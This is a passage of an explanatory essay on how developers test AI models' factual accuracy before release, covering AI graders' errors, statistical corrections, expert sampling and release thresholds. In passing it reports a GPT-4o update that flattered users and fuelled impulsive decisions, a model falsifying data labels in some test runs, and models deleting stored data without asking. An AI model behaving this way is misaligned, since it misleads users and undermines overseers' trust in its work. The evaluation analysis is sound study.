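| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

*Calculated from the published rates.*

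Qwen3-8B, the weakest of these graders, accepted far more wrong answers when it saw the reasoning. The stronger graders handled Qwen3-8B's reasoning well, and two of them used it to catch more errors. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. All four graders accepted most of the wrong answers when they saw DeepSeek's reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong.

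They also tested how much the flow of the text matters. They added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, but the share that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. When the same sentences were at the end instead, it accepted 39.2%. The added sentences had no bearing on whether the answers were right, though a reader might reasonably become suspicious of such odd reasoning.

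On easy questions, a grader's overall accuracy can hide this problem. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of school maths problems correctly. When it graded those answers, it was right 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% with it. Its accuracy rose because it accepted nearly every answer when shown the reasoning, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12.

The graders in this experiment gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and newer models may be harder to fool. Still, a grader that was fairly good at marking one model's answers was very lenient with another's, so a grader's error rate depends on which model's answers it is marking.

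Graders also need to detect when a right answer comes with a wrong reason, because a user may apply that reason to other questions. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write correct answers with deliberately wrong explanations, then asked each model whether its own text gave the right answer for a wrong reason. The average score was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means the models gave the expected verdict about 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05.

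These scores are hard to interpret. Nobody checked separately whether each explanation was wrong, so GPT-5 may have failed at writing bad explanations rather than at spotting them. The expected verdict was always "yes", so a model that always outputs "yes" would score perfectly. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their test doesn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to agree.

When the explanation was incomplete rather than wrong, the average was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. The models may have had trouble with the definition. The prompt's example of an incomplete reason is that 11 is prime because it isn't divisible by 2 or 3, but checking those two divisors is enough for a number below 25. If the models did understand the definition, the result is worrying for practical advice, where omissions do so much damage.

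### Marking one claim at a time

A grader can give a whole answer one score, or split it into claims and check each one. To compare the two methods, Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions with long reference answers and had a language model write five versions of each answer, ranging from a faithful paraphrase to one in which most of the important facts were wrong. In an answer about American independence, the month changes from July to August, then the year from 1776 to 1781, and in the worst version the colonies gain independence from Spain instead of Britain.

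All the graders had the reference. A good grader should give each version a lower score than the one before. Kendall's tau measures how well the scores follow this order, and a value of −1 means they follow it perfectly.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| One score, six models | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Claim by claim, three set-ups | −0.94 to −0.96 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of −0.70 means that the grader put 85% of pairs in the right order, and −0.96 means 98%. The choice of method mattered more than the size of the model. Llama 3.3 70B reached a tau of −0.86 when it gave one overall score, and −0.94 when it only split the answers into claims and a small specialised program compared them with the reference.

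The test gives claim-by-claim marking some advantage, because the damage was done by changing individual facts, one group at a time. It doesn't show that the method would catch a missing safety warning or tell a fatal mistake from a trivial one. The experiments date from 2025, and Gharsallah and colleagues did not thoroughly test graders that reason.

### Graders compared with doctors

Jung and colleagues used claim-by-claim marking on a harder subject. They collected over 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a medical question, and asked models to write the conclusions. A grader then compared each claim in the model's conclusion with the review's summary, and checked whether the model's conclusion included each of the review authors' claims.

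To test the graders, two doctors independently labelled 129 claims for the first check and 119 for the second, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. The best grader, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with the individual doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

| Check | Doctor with doctor | Grader with doctor, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Does the review support the claim? | 69.1% | 69.5% |
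| Does the model's conclusion include the claim? | 83.2% | 85.4% |

The grader did best with reasoning switched off, although Jung and colleagues had expected reasoning to help because the task was difficult even for doctors. On the first check, the grader's accuracy against the doctors' final labels fell from 83.0% to 72.4% when the researchers set reasoning to high and changed nothing else. On the second, it fell from 90.3% to 81.4%.

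The results of the second check suggest why. Of the 45 claims that the models' conclusions included, the grader recognised 36 without reasoning but only 25 with high reasoning. It rarely gave credit for a missing claim (2 of 68 without reasoning and 1 of 68 with high reasoning). More reasoning had made it too strict, apparently because it found more differences in wording to object to.

Without reasoning, the grader made another mistake of the same kind. A model had written that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten acute rhinosinusitis in children. The review covered the common cold and "acute purulent rhinitis". Both doctors accepted that as support, but the grader rejected the claim because the terms differed.

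The reported accuracy is probably a little too high. For each check, Jung and colleagues tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and picked the best one using the same labels they used to measure its accuracy. The best combination for the first check scored 83.0%, but only 78.9% and 78.1% at the two neighbouring randomness settings.

Even a grader that is right about most claims can distort figures about whole answers. The researchers report that between 44.8% and 84.0% of the conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. If a grader wrongly flagged 2% of sound claims as contradictions, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one claim in 45% of perfect conclusions with 30 claims each (1 − 0.98^30). The true shares may therefore be much lower than those reported.

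### Correcting a failure rate

If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can correct its results. Let *s* be the share of bad answers it fails, *c* the share of sound answers it passes, and *x* the true failure rate. The grader fails *s* of the bad answers and 1 − *c* of the sound ones, so the failure rate it reports is

*r* = *sx* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *x*).

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

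How2Bench's grader caught 79.6% of failures and passed 81.4% of sound answers. If such a grader fails 30% of a model's answers, the model's corrected failure rate is (0.30 + 0.814 − 1) / (0.796 + 0.814 − 1), or about 19%. Out of every 100 answers, the grader fails about 15 of the 19 bad ones and about 15 of the 81 sound ones, so about half of the answers it fails are sound.

The formula assumes that the human labels used to estimate *s* and *c* are right, that the samples were large enough to measure both rates well, and that the rates also hold for the new model's answers. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the grader passed only 75% of the new model's sound answers instead of 81.4%, the corrected rate would be 9%. If it caught only 60% of the failures, the corrected rate would be 28%.

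Errors of this kind can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A fails 20% of the time and the grader catches 79.6% of its failures, while model B fails 25% of the time but writes so persuasively that the grader catches only half. If the grader passes 81.4% of each model's sound answers, it will flag about 31% of A's answers as failures and 26% of B's. B will look better than A despite failing more often, and a correction that uses the same rates for both models won't fix the ranking.

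### Adding a small expert sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption by measuring the grader's error on the answers under test. Suppose a grader marks 12% of 10,000 answers as failures. Experts then check 400 of the 10,000 and find failures in 15%, while the grader marked 11% of the same 400 as failures. The grader's figure was 4 percentage points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%.

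The experts' figure was 15%. The estimate is higher because the grader found a lower failure rate in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the 400 sampled answers happened to be slightly better than average.

The 400 answers must be drawn at random from the 10,000 so that the grader's error on the sample estimates its error on the rest. Suppose the experts checked only answers the grader had failed, and agreed with 80% of those verdicts. The correction would be 80% − 100%, and the estimate would be −8%, which is impossible. The experts would have seen the grader's false alarms but none of the failures it missed. A sample of answers that users had complained about would also be misleading, since it would contain too many failures of the kind users notice.

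How much the grader adds depends on how often it disagrees with the experts. The 400 expert verdicts alone would give a margin of error of about ±3.5 percentage points. If the grader missed failures in 7% of the sample and raised false alarms in 3%, adding its 10,000 verdicts would cut the margin to about ±3.1 points, as much as adding about 100 expert verdicts would. If it missed failures in only 4.5% and raised false alarms in 0.5%, its verdicts would improve precision as much as adding nearly 600 expert verdicts.

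A poor grader can make the estimate less precise. With the error rates of How2Bench's grader and a true failure rate of 15%, the margin of error would be about 4.2 points, wider than with the experts alone. In that case, researchers can give the grader's verdicts less weight or ignore them.

### Shared mistakes

AI graders can mark thousands of answers overnight, and they are fairly consistent. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, an average of 92.3% of each test's runs gave that test's most common verdict. In Jung and colleagues' test, the grader matched the doctors about as well as another doctor would.

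But a grader that replaces all the doctors, rather than just one, applies its mistakes to every answer. If fifty doctors share the marking equally, one doctor's odd belief about antibiotics affects only a fiftieth of the answers. Running the grader again won't help, because it will probably repeat the same mistakes.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after adjusting for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This evidence is weak because it rests on differences between about ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic.

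A different model may not be an independent check either. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite research in which leading models often made the same mistakes, and other studies in which graders favoured their own writing. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, it made little difference whether Qwen3-8B judged its answers as their author or as a separate grader that saw the reasoning. It accepted 61.4% of them immediately after writing them and 61.7% as a separate grader, although only 36.6% were correct.

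Graders may also reward length. For example, padding raised scores on How2Bench. According to research that Gharsallah and colleagues cite, some small programs built to check claims can give higher scores when someone adds empty phrases such as "the document discusses", though ordinary language models are harder to fool this way.

These weaknesses matter most when a developer trains a model using the same grader that later tests it. As in the experiment with three AI judges, the grader may then accept more wrong answers although the model is no more accurate. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time both before and after training, but the share of failures the grader catches drops from 79.6% to 50%. The grader's reported failure rate would fall from 31% to 25%. A developer who corrected both figures using the grader's error rates from before training would conclude that the model's failure rate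 had halved, from 20% to 10%. Experts who checked a new random sample would still find a failure rate of about 20%.

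## Which tests should a model pass before release?

A developer can measure a model's accuracy fairly well before release by using AI graders and having experts check a random sample. OpenAI publishes some accuracy results with its models, but these don't show how often an ordinary user will get a wrong answer or what result would have stopped the release.

### What developers test and publish

In August 2026 OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT. The system card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports error rates on three sets of prompts. One set resembles fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, another contains conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and the last has difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An AI grader with web access looked for errors, and OpenAI counted faulty claims and faulty responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model, had error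 rates about 60% lower than its predecessor's on all three sets.

OpenAI chose these prompts because models often get them wrong, and it warns in the card that the error rates don't reflect everyday use. The results show only that Sol makes fewer errors than the previous model.

The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card reports only one test, which uses conversations in which users had flagged an error. OpenAI measured how often Astra's new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. It expects both rates to be much higher than in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for two smaller models, also lists only this test under hallucinations. Users flag only the errors they notice, so these conversations will rarely cover subjects in which errors usually go unnoticed.

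On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI also corrected the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. The corrected score on HealthBench Professional is 64.7, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's change log doesn't give the old scores or explain what was wrong with the settings. A dated correction is still better than the unannounced changes to Astra's launch page.

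Readers can't tell how precise the 4.2% hallucination rate on the launch page is. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the card doesn't give the number of test items. The margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points either way with 500 independent items, and about 0.4 with 10,000.

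OpenAI seems to treat accuracy more as a selling point than as a condition of release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the safety of Astra's launch, none of which concerns factual accuracy. But *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the launch page for the smaller models, has a heading for factuality between those for professional work and coding.

A decline in accuracy doesn't necessarily stop a release. On 29 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It also scored lower on all four versions of HealthBench, falling from 27.2 to 22.8 on the hard one.

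Releasing the new version may have been reasonable. It still made fewer factual errors than the August model, and many people prefer short answers without flattery. But OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, without exact figures, and the public doesn't know how large an increase the company would have accepted.

Anthropic had experts work with a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as part of its assessment of biological risks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's November 2026 card, which describes the exercise. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But the card also reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research with only superficial relevance and overestimating how new an idea was. A test of short factual questions would have missed these faults.

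### Who checks from outside, and what the law requires

Several outside groups tested Astra for dangerous behaviour before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack systems outside its assignment or sabotage safety research. Apollo Research had three days to look for deception. These tests matter, but a model could pass them all and still leave out the depth when giving instructions for building a birdhouse.

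Artificial Analysis independently checks factual accuracy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the company's overall index as an independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. However, the company cannot delay a release, and its accuracy test, AA-Omniscience, consists of short questions. HalluHard tests longer answers with sources, but developers had already replaced the models it tested by the time many people read the results.

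According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by which measure.

This duty does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. A general chatbot that gives advice about birdhouses is in neither group.

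The European Commission's *Recital 74* says the right level of accuracy under the Act depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy. A company might therefore try to declare a high score on a test that has little to do with its customers' problems.

Still, authorities can test a system against the figure declared in its instructions, as the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded points out in *What Article 15 actually asks for*. The newsletter also notes that Article 9 requires companies to choose their measures before testing. That would be good practice for chatbots too, since a developer who chooses the measure after testing can pick the most flattering one.

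### When good results outweighed the testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company weighed conflicting evidence before the release. The case is weak evidence about the accuracy of reasoning models, because GPT-4o is not a reasoning model and flattery is different from factual error.

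The automated tests and the A/B test generally looked good. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch because the users in the A/B test had responded well.

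The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was endorsing people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

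The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions. I think he is right, mainly because the A/B test was not independent of the training, whereas the testers' doubts, though vague, came from a different source. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and the A/B test judged the result by the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward flattery, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model.

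This case doesn't justify letting testers veto a release on a feeling. People know about it because the testers turned out to be right, and outsiders don't know how often testers have doubted updates that were fine. A vague doubt is a good reason to delay the release for a few days and test for the suspected fault. Checking a few hundred conversations for flattery might have been enough here.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. The Luna update shows that this promise doesn't rule out releasing a version that makes more errors than the one it replaces.

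### A test programme

The programme below combines steps supported by separate studies and cases. It is not an established standard, and the evidence doesn't show how well the steps work together. Before starting, the developer should write down what it will measure and which results would stop the release.

The test should begin with real requests, stripped of personal details. The developer sorts them by field and by how much harm a wrong answer could do, then draws a random sample from each group. Fields need separate samples because a model can be good in one and poor in another, as Qwen3 8B was on How2Bench.

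High-stakes requests need a larger sample than their share of traffic would give them, so the developer has to weight the results by each group's share of traffic to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose 5% of requests are high-stakes, and testers sample 1,000 of those and 1,000 others. If 6% of the high-stakes answers and 2% of the others fail, then 4% of the tested answers fail, but the failure rate in everyday use is only 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.2%.

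The developer then runs every request several times in the configuration that users will get, because settings can change the result a great deal. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* reports OpenAI's results on prompts that tend to provoke errors, where GPT-6.1 Terra had an error rate of 16.7% at low reasoning effort and 4.3% at the maximum. Publishing only the 4.3% figure would mislead anyone using the low setting. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August update at the lowest setting because that setting covers the vast majority of use.

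Repeated runs show whether a model gives different advice to people with the same problem, but they add less information than new requests. If *n* requests each have *m* answers, and *ρ* is the correlation between failures on the same request, the answers are worth about

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 300 requests, five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 answers are worth only about 500.

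AI graders can do the first round of marking. One grader should open the sources and check the claims against them, as in HalluHard. Another should look for critical failures, as in How2Bench, using a list of what a complete answer must contain. For instructions on building a birdhouse, that list would include every dimension and every tool. If the developer used a grader to train the model, the developer should use a different one for this test, because the model may have learned to satisfy the first.

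Experts then review a random share of all the answers and every high-stakes answer, including those the graders passed. They should not know which model wrote an answer or what the grader decided. The developer can use the random share to correct the graders' figures. It's also worth planting some known errors, as in *EduPanel*, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether an answer is good when an expert finds no fault with it.

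Next, the developer recruits people who need the advice, randomly assigns them to the new model, the old one or whatever they would normally use, and records how many reach their goal. In the British medical trial, this revealed a problem that neither exam questions nor simulated patients had predicted. If a real attempt would be dangerous, participants can work under supervision or say what they would do.

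Finally, the developer releases the model to a small share of users and expands the release only if the results remain good. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google offered the model to cyber defenders first. Starting with that group makes sense for limiting misuse, but an accuracy trial needs a random sample of ordinary users.

The developer should also decide before the release when it would withdraw the new model. Suppose the old model fails critically in 2% of answers, and reviewers check 1,000 random answers from the new one. The developer could agree to restore the old model if the reviewers find 32 or more critical failures. If the new model is no worse than the old, this would happen less than 1% of the time. If its failure rate has doubled to 4%, the reviewers would find that many about nine times in ten. The developer has to keep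 the old version ready, since the GPT-4o rollback took around a day.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Changes in a specific skill | Faults outside the marking scheme, and errors in the answer key | Low per run, but the tasks need regular repair |
| AI grader | False claims and many critical failures in thousands of answers | Persuasive errors and omissions missing from its checklist | Low, plus expert labels to measure its mistakes |
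| Blinded expert review | Dangerous or unworkable advice in the expert's field | Subtle errors in long answers and problems in other fields | About an hour for an answer with ten medical claims |
| User trial | Misunderstandings, missing details and practical obstacles | Rare failures and harm that appears later | High, since it needs recruitment and often weeks of work |
| A/B test | Changes in satisfaction and use | Errors that users like or don't notice | Low for the company, but users bear the risk |
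| Staged release with sampled answers | Unexpected requests and rarer failures | Harm that happens outside the chat | Continuing review, and some users receive bad advice |

*Methods for testing accuracy. The hour of expert review assumes six minutes per claim, as in the study of Cochrane reviews.*

### How many answers a test needs

A test with no failures can still hide a high failure rate if it is small. If a model fails with probability *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of *n* good answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

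(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model answers every test question without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of questions, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With 300 clean answers, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time. With 30, the bound is about 10%, which is useless for medical advice. A claim of less than one failure in 10,000 would require about 30,000 clean answers.

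A small sample can easily miss a rare fault. In Apollo's test of Astra, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, or 0.17%. At that rate, Apollo would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsified labels in 300 runs (0.9983^300). Apollo also found no falsification in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm of inaccurate data. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on the falsification rate for this one task with that prompt is 0.015%.

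The bound doesn't apply to other tasks. In September OpenAI added a similar warning to the Astra card, saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. If a model answers 300 questions about gardening without a failure, its developer can't claim on that basis that it is safe for questions about drugs.

Requiring a perfect result also rules out many good models. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of giving 300 answers without a failure, so it would usually be rejected even though its true failure rate is well below 1%. A larger test can allow a few failures.

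| Failures found | Answers needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

*Independent answers needed for a 95% upper bound below 1%.*

The developer must choose the number of answers in advance. If it starts with 300, finds a failure and then keeps adding answers until the result looks acceptable, it gets several chances to pass, and the 95% no longer holds.

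Comparing two models takes many more answers if the difference is small. Suppose the old model fails 5% of the time and the new one 4%. The developer wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, which statisticians call 80% power. Each model then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01²

answers, or roughly 6,700. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Larger differences are much easier to detect. About 900 answers per model are enough to distinguish 5% from 2.5%.

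The developer can save a lot of work by giving both models the same prompts, because both tend to fail on the same hard ones. Suppose both models fail on 3% of the prompts, only the old one fails on another 2%, and only the new one fails on another 1%. The failure rates are again 5% and 4%, but only the 3% of prompts on which exactly one model fails help show which is better. The test then needs about 2,350 prompts per model instead of 6,700. If the two models' failures overlapped no more than chance would predict, using the same prompts would not reduce the number needed per model.

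An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. For a model with a 4.2% error rate, a difference of a few points could mean anything from almost no errors to nearly twice as many. Adding test items reduces only the random part of this variation and doesn't correct errors caused by a misconfigured test.

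### Why severe failures need their own count

A wrong date and a fatal drug dose count the same in a single error rate. Suppose model A makes 40 minor errors in 1,000 answers and no dangerous ones, while model B makes 16 minor errors and 4 dangerous ones. A hospital should prefer A, even though B makes half as many errors.

Giving dangerous errors more weight in the score helps only if the weight is high enough. With a weight of 5, B would score 36 (16 + 4 × 5) and still beat A's 40, but with a weight of 10 it would score 56 and lose. No weight is obviously right, and whatever the weight, a developer could make up for another dangerous error by removing enough minor ones. It's better to set a separate limit on dangerous errors that a model has to meet however good its other results are.

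Counting dangerous errors separately also shows whether the test is large enough. In a test of 1,000 answers, an overall error rate of 4% gives about 40 errors, which is enough to estimate the rate roughly. But if one answer in 2,000 is dangerous, a test of that size will find no dangerous answers about 61% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 2,000, the developer would need about 6,000 high-stakes answers with no dangerous errors.

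OpenAI could sort factual errors by severity, as it already does with misbehaviour in another part of the Astra card. It reran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor rated the models' behaviour from 0 to 4. Minor problems (1 or 2) appeared in 13.62% of Astra's runs. Serious ones (3 or higher), such as deleting stored data without asking, appeared in 34 runs, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for Sol. A single rate would have hidden the 34 serious cases among more than 7,000 minor ones.

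An error's severity rating has to depend on the user's situation as well as the wording. A wrong emergency number might be harmless in a quiz but not in medical advice. Reviewers therefore need to see the whole request when they rate an error, and at least some of them should know the field.

### Cost, delay and learning from real use

Expert review is expensive. Suppose experts check 400 randomly chosen answers and 1,000 high-stakes ones, spending an hour on each. That takes 1,400 hours, or a week's work for 35 people. At $150 an hour, the review costs $210,000, or twice that if two experts read every answer. A small company might not be able to afford this for every release.

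The cost is a weaker excuse for the largest developers. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, not counting the computing used by the models that carried out the attacks. Companies evidently pay for extensive testing when they think a failure would be serious enough. A smaller company could publish a smaller test and make a weaker claim.

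The pace of releases is a harder problem. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November. OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-6 Luna after only 22 days. A trial in which people build furniture or recover from an illness could easily take longer than that, so its results would apply to a model the company had already withdrawn.

Developers can do much of the preparation before a model is ready. Experts can write the checklists and agree on what counts as a dangerous error, and a standing panel can start reviewing on the day the model is finished. Developers should replace some of the test requests each time, since a model trained on an old test may have memorized it.

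A full user trial for every update is unrealistic. A reasonable compromise would be to run one for each new generation of models and use AI graders and a smaller expert sample for the updates in between. But the developer shouldn't skip testing just because an update looks minor. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and Luna's shorter answers came with more factual errors.

Delaying a release can also harm users if the new model is better than the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests, so every extra week of testing would have left people with the less accurate model. This is a good argument against demanding near perfection before a release, but it doesn't justify skipping the comparison with the old model, because without that comparison the company doesn't know whether a delay harms or protects users.

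Some developers would say that real use is the best test, since no set of prompts covers everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask. OpenAI's August update provides evidence for this. In automated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. The simulated conversations were deliberately hard, so both results may be right. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

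Developers learn from real use only about the errors that somebody notices and reports, unless they also check a random sample of answers. Many readers of medical advice accept wrong answers. Someone who follows bad advice may never connect it with what went wrong later, so a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the advice worked.

Testing on users also exposes them to the errors. If a company with 500 million weekly users gives a new model to 1% of them, 5 million people get it. If each asks one question in the first week and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, 500 people get a dangerous answer. A test of 300 answers before release would almost certainly miss a fault that rare, so the staged release is still necessary. But if the fault affected one answer in 100, 50,000 people would get a dangerous answer, and the same test would have about a 95% chance of finding the fault before release.
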